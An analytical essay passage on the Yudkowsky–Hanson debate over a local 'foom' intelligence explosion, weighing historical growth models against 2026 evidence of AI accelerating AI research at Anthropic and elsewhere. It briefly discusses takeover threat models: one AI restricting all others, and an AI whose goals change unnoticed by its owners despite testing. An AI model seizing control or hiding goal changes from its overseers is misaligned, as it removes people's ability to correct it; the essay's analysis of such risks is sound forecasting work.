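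### Faster engineers

Yudkowsky doubts that the record applies mainly because AI would change what produced it. He asked Kurzweil why a graph projecting computing power kept to the same steady curve even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would supply the inventions that kept the curve going. Yudkowsky thought this confused cause and effect. Chips had improved at their historical pace because engineers thinking at human speed were solving problems of a certain difficulty. Engineers who thought a million times as fast would experience the time between Socrates's birth and Alan Turing's death in 21 hours. Yudkowsky thought it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

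Economists have a similar principle called the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. For years, while the central bank was trying to moderate inflation, American unemployment had been lower when inflation was higher. When the bank tolerated more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the causes of people's behavior, because a pattern can break down when those causes change.

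Yudkowsky argued that innovations throughout history, such as farming, science and computers, gave people more resources, but people could not use those resources to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better ways for neurons to work together. Past growth rates therefore came from minds that stayed about the same while everything around them improved, whereas an AI could spend its resources on improving its own mind.

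In 2008 Yudkowsky used the term "weak inside view" for loose reasoning from causes, which predicts a direction but not a precise outcome, such as a household finishing its kitchen on 12 May. For example, if engineers run on the chips they design, better chips will make them faster at designing the next ones. Progress should then speed up, but nobody can say exactly when or by how much. Yudkowsky admitted that his own predictions were vague and that it is hard to fit complicated models to limited data. He thought Hanson claimed to know too much in forecasting a world economy that doubles every month to a year.

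They also disagreed about what AI would add. Hanson's economic model dealt with copies of human minds, so it mainly increased the number of workers. Yudkowsky thought larger or faster minds would usually be worth more than extra ones, and better-designed minds would be worth the most, since no number of chimpanzees can do the work of one scientist. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean considering it negligible, and that useful models nearly always leave out something important. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought that leaving out size, speed and design made Hanson's estimates too low.

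The changed-causes objection is a good reason to distrust old growth rates, but it gives less support to the claim that one project will pull ahead of the rest. AI could speed up copying as well as inventing, as Davidson suggested. Some of the old limits on leaders also had little to do with how fast anyone thought. Customers would still share in the gains from a cheaper product if a machine had invented it, and rivals could still unite against a leader.

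### One explosion or many

In section 3.9 of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky discussed who would lead. He described two extreme cases, which differ in many ways that need not occur together.

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different for projects to trade improvements | Similar enough to trade them freely |
| Research | Leaders keep most of it secret | Selling an innovation pays better than hiding it |
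| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Source of an AI's progress | Mostly its own changes to itself | Mostly other AIs and published research |
| Very large AIs | Act as one coordinated system | Split into parts with their own goals |
| Small leads | A late burst makes them enormous | Followers catch up by using cheaper knowledge |
| Outcome | One AI can restrict all the others | Much trade and nobody in overall control |

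He thought that large enough returns on self-improvement could outweigh every other factor. His deliberately absurd example is a trick that gives whoever finds it superintelligence five seconds later. A competitor is very unlikely to find the same trick within those five seconds, and the finder has no reason to sell it, because using it alone for five seconds is worth more than any price. In a milder version, the closest rival is seven days behind, and a burst of progress at the end turns that lag into a huge technological gap. As in the lag formula, a week matters this much only if the leader's power multiplies within a week.

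Yudkowsky leaned toward the local case, mostly because he expected very large returns and to a lesser extent because of incompatible designs. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas, which helped persuade him that a global explosion was "not completely unthinkable". He also thought the two outcomes might be close enough for policy to decide between them.

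Yudkowsky's argument for a local takeoff therefore depends mainly on how large the returns are, and the historical record contains few cases of minds that improved other minds. A global takeoff would not necessarily be safe for people, who might fall behind even if thousands of AIs advanced together. Yudkowsky compared people in that situation to poor countries whose laws keep out foreign investment.

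The AI industry of 2026 has features of both cases. The leading models are all large neural networks, and distillation can crudely transfer what one model has learned to another. But only a few developers lead the industry. They keep much of their best research secret, and each uses its own models to build the next ones.

### Why Hanson was not persuaded

In June 2008, before the main debate began, Hanson expected people to offer "excuses" for treating the next great transition as an exception, as investors had done when they thought the old rules did not apply to internet companies. He thought people who make such claims are usually wrong and often have some knowledge or cleverness to show off. He recommended a "wary open mind".

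This is sound advice about weak arguments, but some cases really are exceptions. Nothing in the earlier history of explosives pointed to the atomic bomb, so the physicists who foresaw one had to argue that nuclear energy was different.

In his second reply, Hanson gave a reason to trust the physicists more than Yudkowsky. He argued that new theories and concepts are far too easy to invent, so one should test them on familiar problems before applying them to the distant future. Economists have tested ideas such as trade, competition and diffusion for generations. "Recursivity" and "optimization power", which Yudkowsky used to describe what minds do, have no comparable record.

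Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear chain reaction supports both his argument and Hanson's. On 2 December 1942, in Chicago, Enrico Fermi started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction. He had calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite would reach this point between its 56th and 57th layers. The multiplication factor k reached 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. A forecast based only on earlier neutron counts would have failed badly, as Yudkowsky would expect. But Fermi could do better only because he understood neutrons and uranium very well, as Hanson would insist, and nobody yet understands AI research well enough to make such a calculation.

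Hanson's third reply is that foom needs several unusual things to happen together, some of which he listed in a March 2023 post on Overcoming Bias. One small venture would have to find an extremely powerful innovation and stop every other venture from using it while its own power grew explosively. Its system would have to be far smarter in almost every important area, cope with the coordination problems of its enormous new size, and act on its own plans and goals rather than serve as a tool.

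Later in 2023, he put the chance of the whole scenario well under 1%. He argued that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. But they are probably not independent, because an AI that improved itself suddenly would be likely to get better at many things, and its owner would have an unusually strong reason to keep it secret. If a very lumpy advance still has a 10% chance, and each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 2.5%, 25 times as high.

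Hanson's scenario also included a radical change in the AI's goals, which its owners failed to notice despite heavy testing. His estimate therefore covers a narrower event than local takeoff, since it excludes an AI that took over the world on its owners' instructions.

In the March post, Hanson conceded that the human, farming and industrial revolutions may each have come from a single underlying innovation. He added that large parts of the world had grown together each time, "not one tiny part suddenly exterminating all the rest". That is true of industry and partly true of farming, but it is hard to reconcile with his own earlier account of the first humans, in which a few thousand individuals became the ancestors of nearly everyone alive.

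He still held this view in July 2024, when he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira. According to Shapira, Hanson put the chance that AI would destroy humanity below 1%, while Shapira put it at around 50%. Hanson judged progress by how many jobs AI had taken over and thought human-level AI might be a century away.

### What happened at Anthropic

In a note added to his 2023 post about models like ChatGPT, Hanson wrote that such a system could not even attempt foom unless it was very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI. By 2026, AI was doing a growing share of this work.

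The closest outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

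All of these numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

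The acceleration may already have passed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when AI has made progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's study that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

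### Is the loop strong enough?

The pace of progress can double without the process being able to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of the loop by multiplying three responses: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort increases with better AI, and how much AI improves with better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. The paper calculates that this requires AI research to become at least 15% more productive each time models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It roughly estimates the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at 9%.

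Nine divided by 15 gives a loop strength of about 0.6, which one can treat like Yudkowsky's k. If people and chips keep increasing at their usual rate, a loop of this strength eventually makes progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop, since 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. METR's figure of about two is therefore what one might expect from a loop still too weak to sustain itself. A small further increase in strength would speed up progress much more, to five times the no-loop rate at 0.8 and ten times at 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

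The 9% is weak evidence because it comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey of this kind. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

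However, bottlenecks may not be visible until other work has sped up. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step no longer needs any computing power, the same training still needs half as much as before, so overall efficiency can only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Experiments may be another limit. By one estimate they cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

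AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research is therefore not enough to produce superintelligence. A laboratory with such an AI could lead the world in AI research and still add little to its share of the economy.

### One loop or several

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Yudkowsky's claim that the causes of progress are changing, because AI now does some of the research. But it does not yet show a feedback loop confined to one project. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use their own models to build better ones and spend their revenue on more chips. Their strongest public models are close in capability, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of them.

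METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, though according to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two other possible explanations. Tests may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or the company may tune its models to the tests less than others do.

Even if the difference were real, it would not amount to foom. Suppose Anthropic progressed at twice the old pace and everyone else at 1.4 times the old pace. In a year, Anthropic would gain 0.6 years of old-pace progress on its rivals, which they would need about five months to make up. At its growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue takes more than five months to double, and it would have to double about 12.5 times to reach half of the world economy.

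A widening gap between one company's unreleased models and everyone else's would be better evidence of a local loop, especially if rivals could not close the gap even after hiring the company's staff or studying its products. Outsiders cannot see most of the information needed to check this. The secrecy is some evidence for the local case, since companies hide results they think rivals could use. But it also suggests that rivals could copy those results if they learned of them.

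The new evidence still affects the chance of a local takeoff, which is roughly the probability of a self-sustaining loop times the probability that one project dominates if such a loop occurs. Suppose someone in 2023 put both at 5%, which gives a 0.25% chance of a local takeoff. If the evidence from Anthropic raises the first probability to 40% and leaves the second unchanged, that chance rises to 2%. This person's estimate would then exceed Hanson's 1%, even though they had learned nothing about whether one project can keep its lead.
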